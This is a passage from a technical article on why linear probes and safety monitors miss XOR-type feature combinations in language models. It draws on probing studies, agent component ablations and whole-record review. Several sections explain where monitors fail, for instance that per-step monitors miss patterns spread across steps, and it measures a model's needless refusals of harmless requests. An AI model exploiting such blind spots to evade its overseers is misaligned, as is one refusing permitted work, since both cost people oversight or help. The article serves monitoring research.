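Adding the two middle conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ + 2c is positive. Since c is negative, w₁ + w₂ + c must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, as the rule "a or b" does, so 75% accuracy on balanced data is no evidence that a probe has found an XOR.

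Concept bottleneck models, which predict a class from named concepts, usually have the same limitation. Turan and colleagues point out that most of them apply a linear classifier to the concepts, so they fail at tasks such as counting.

A probe on a language model's activations may have an easier task, because the network could already have computed the XOR and stored it in a separate direction that the probe can read.

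### XORs inside language models

Samuel Marks doubted that language models represent the XORs of arbitrary pairs of features, and ran experiments to disprove a claim by another researcher, Rohin Shah, that they do. The results, reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024), supported Shah. Marks put either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Linear probes on a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B could detect whether a statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. They could also recover the XORs of these features with near-perfect accuracy, including "begins with Alice" XOR "contains not", which has no obvious use to the model.

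Marks found good evidence that the XOR comes from something the model learned, rather than from a space with 5,120 dimensions containing a suitable direction by chance. Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but they no longer beat 75% on the XOR.

The finding helps a monitor that looks for an XOR but hurts one that looks for a basic feature. Suppose an overseer trains a probe to detect whether a statement is true, using only statements about geography. In that data, "true" always has the same value as "true XOR not about geography", so the probe learns a mixture of both. On other subjects, the two features have opposite values. If the directions for both features were equally strong, they would cancel out and accuracy would fall to 50%.

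Real probes often do better than this. In Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, though one trained on statements without "not" worked much less well on statements with it. Probes probably do better because the XOR directions are weaker. "Not" and "Alice" showed up in the first and third principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

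Replies to the post suggest that the effect isn't universal. One person tried sentiment in Amazon reviews with a different model and got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, which is no better than predicting "a or b". Another reported that probes on the small model Pythia-70m beat 75% only in the last layer at step 16,000, early in training. These checks were informal, but they give reason not to assume that a probe can read any given XOR.

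The number of dimensions also limits which XORs a linear probe can read. One reply contains a proof that making the XOR of every subset of n features linearly readable takes roughly 2 to the power of n/2 dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions are too few for 25 features, and language models represent far more features than that. A linear probe must therefore be unable to read at least some of the larger XORs.

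### Where the readable XORs come from

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers an explanation from a toy model. Newgas trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which only three were on at a time. Each neuron ended up giving every input one of two weights, a positive or a negative one. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: A (positive for both), B1 (positive for the first only), B2 (positive for the second only) and C (negative for both). With typical weights and no interference from other inputs, their activations are:

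| First input | Second input | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes AND as 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2). Because the four columns are linearly independent, a weighted sum of them can produce any function of the two inputs. For example, XOR can be read out as 6.7 × (B1 + B2) − 13.3 × C, even though the network wasn't trained to compute it.

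This would also explain why probes for basic features usually work. A probe can read the first input with weights no larger than 4 in magnitude, but reading the XOR requires a weight of 13.3. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the basic feature when both fit the data. The explanation is plausible, but language models must meet many other demands and may not use circuits of this kind.

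When a network's task requires an XOR, a probe can read the XOR only after the network has computed it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) studied a small two-layer transformer that predicts a row of cells in which each new value is the XOR of three neighbouring values. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbours but did no better than chance on the XOR. After the second layer, they read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. A monitor reading only the first layer's output would have had to compute the XOR from the neighbours itself.

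### Combining the scores of several probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measure how much combining probe scores nonlinearly helps. They hid two binary features in a 64-dimensional space without computing their XOR. A linear probe for whether the two features matched was right 50.1% of the time. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, was always right.

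They then gave two Pythia models short texts stating whether A, B and C were true, and trained a probe for each fact. These probes were perfect at every layer tested. The researchers combined the three probe scores to predict the parity of the facts, and measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). A weighted sum of the scores had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48. Adding products of two scores raised this to at most 0.68, and adding products of three raised it to at least 0.999.

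This doesn't contradict Marks, whose probes had access to all the activations and could use any XOR the model had computed. Lee and Kondor's combining rule received only three scores, as a monitor built from separate alarms would.

Their most practical test concerns two opposite errors, answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. A reply is an error if exactly one of "the request is harmful" and "the model refused" is true, so errors are the XOR of these two features. They trained one probe for each feature using 2,000 replies from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the AUROC of three ways to combine probe scores, on this test and on a grammar task in which a rule had to decide whether a subject and a verb agree in number.

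| Task | Weighted sum | All products of two scores | One product of two weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer or needless refusal | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Subject and verb agree, Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Subject and verb agree, Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The separate probes for harm and refusal scored 0.999 and 0.992, so nearly all of the weighted sum's errors came from how it combined them. The sum probably still reached 0.906 on an XOR because one of the model's two errors, answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one, was much more common than the other. If most of the model's errors were answers to harmful requests, "harmful minus refused" would be a good score for detecting them. But that score is lowest when the model refuses a harmless request, so the monitor would rate the rarer error as the safest case. An overseer who looked only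 at the overall 0.906 wouldn't notice this.

Allowing every interaction can lead to overfitting, as it did in the grammar task. That task has 60 scores, and a rule with all their squares and products has almost 1,900 terms. This rule fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on new data than a rule with a single product. An overseer with a good idea of which interaction to expect would do better to restrict the monitor to that one.

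### Five agent components in all 32 combinations

Developers of language-model agents often judge a component, such as memory, by adding or removing it and watching the score. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), each consisting of extra instructions in the prompt. Liu measured the agent's performance rather than information about a class, but the problem of judging parts one at a time is the same.

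The main experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA questions, with each answer scored from 0 to 1 by how well its words match the correct answer. The effect of adding structured reasoning depends heavily on which other components are present. The last column gives the change in the average score over ten random seeds, where Liu reports it.

| Already present | Without structured reasoning | With it | Change | Change over ten seeds |
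|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.047 | 0.099 | +0.052 | – |
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.217 | −0.067 | −0.018 |
| Tool use, planning | 0.204 | 0.147 | −0.057 | −0.041 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.271 | +0.059 | +0.027 |
| Tool use, planning, reflection | 0.160 | 0.254 | +0.094 | – |
| All four others | 0.142 | 0.210 | +0.068 | – |

Whether a developer would keep structured reasoning depends on which agent they tested it on. Adding it improved a bare agent but worsened one that had only tool use, and removing it worsened the full agent. None of these tests would show the developer that the best agent in this experiment had tool use alone (0.284).

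The table also shows why such results need repetition. Averaged over ten seeds, the effects kept the same signs but shrank. Reflection and structured reasoning each lowered the score when added to tool use, but their combined effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 0.126 with one seed and 0.045 over ten. The combination with planning that scored 0.254 with one seed averaged 0.170 over ten.

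Liu's search for interactions faced the multiple-testing penalty even with five components, because there are 325 ways to compare a component's effect in a smaller set with its effect in a larger one. In 18 of the 20 largest discrepancies, the component was harmful in the smaller set and helpful in the larger one. But none of the 20 was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.015%. The tests also aren't independent, because they all reuse the same 32 scores.

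An additive model, which gives each component a fixed effect, explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. This seems too strong, because tool use alone accounts for 86% of the variation. Part of its effect is an artefact, because only agents with tool use were told how to submit a final answer. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variation. Adding interactions between pairs of components didn't improve the model's predictions of scores that weren't used to fit it, but 32 noisy scores are very few for estimating the 16 parameters of the larger model.

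The evidence against adding components one at a time is also weaker than Liu suggests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the best agent combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. It solved 43%, compared with 24% for the full agent and 22% for tool use alone. In the paper's own results, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%. This contradicts Liu's claim that a developer who started with tool use would stop there because every single addition makes the agent worse. A developer adding one component at a time would therefore have found the best agent on both tasks.

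A component's score on one model may also not carry over to another. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the HotpotQA score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 0.072 and raised that of the 70-billion-parameter version by the same amount, with one seed each. The choice of components hardly mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored between 0.395 and 0.398 with every combination tested.

### Reviewing the whole record

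An overseer can judge the whole record at once instead of choosing groups in advance. In principle, this can reveal synergy in groups of any size, but it takes more resources and isn't certain to work.

When the reviewer is a language model, the extra computation comes mainly from attention, which compares every token with earlier ones. A record with 100 steps of 100 tokens each requires about 100 times as many comparisons when the model reads it whole as when it reads each step separately. This is practical for a sample of records, or for those that a per-step monitor scores as borderline. But if the per-step monitor alone decides which records get a full review, it will never select one because of a parity across steps, so some records have to be chosen at random.

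Joint review can reduce false alarms. If a step-by-step reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, 63% of harmless records with 100 steps will contain at least one flag. A reviewer who gives one verdict per record, with the same 1% error rate, flags only 1% of harmless records. However, that reviewer has only one label per record to learn from, and many more patterns might fit those labels by accident.

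A verdict on a whole 100-step record is harder for a person to check than a flag on one step, because it may not show where to look. Removing one step at a time and reviewing the record again can help locate the cause, but this takes another 100 reviews and misses evidence that appears in more than one step.

A reviewer that can see the whole record may still fail to combine its parts. Riedl and Rosas cite evidence that language models do worse when a user spreads instructions over several turns, even just two, although the entire conversation remains available. They conjecture that the models fail to process the pieces jointly, and predict that performance will drop more on tasks with more synergy. An overseer can test a reviewer for this weakness by planting combinations whose parts are harmless on their own and counting how many the reviewer finds.

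A compromise that takes less computation is to describe each record by a small number of meaningful features and test their combinations. With 20 features there are only 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a person can understand an alarm such as "harmless request, refused". The monitor still cannot detect any combination that involves something the 20 features leave out.
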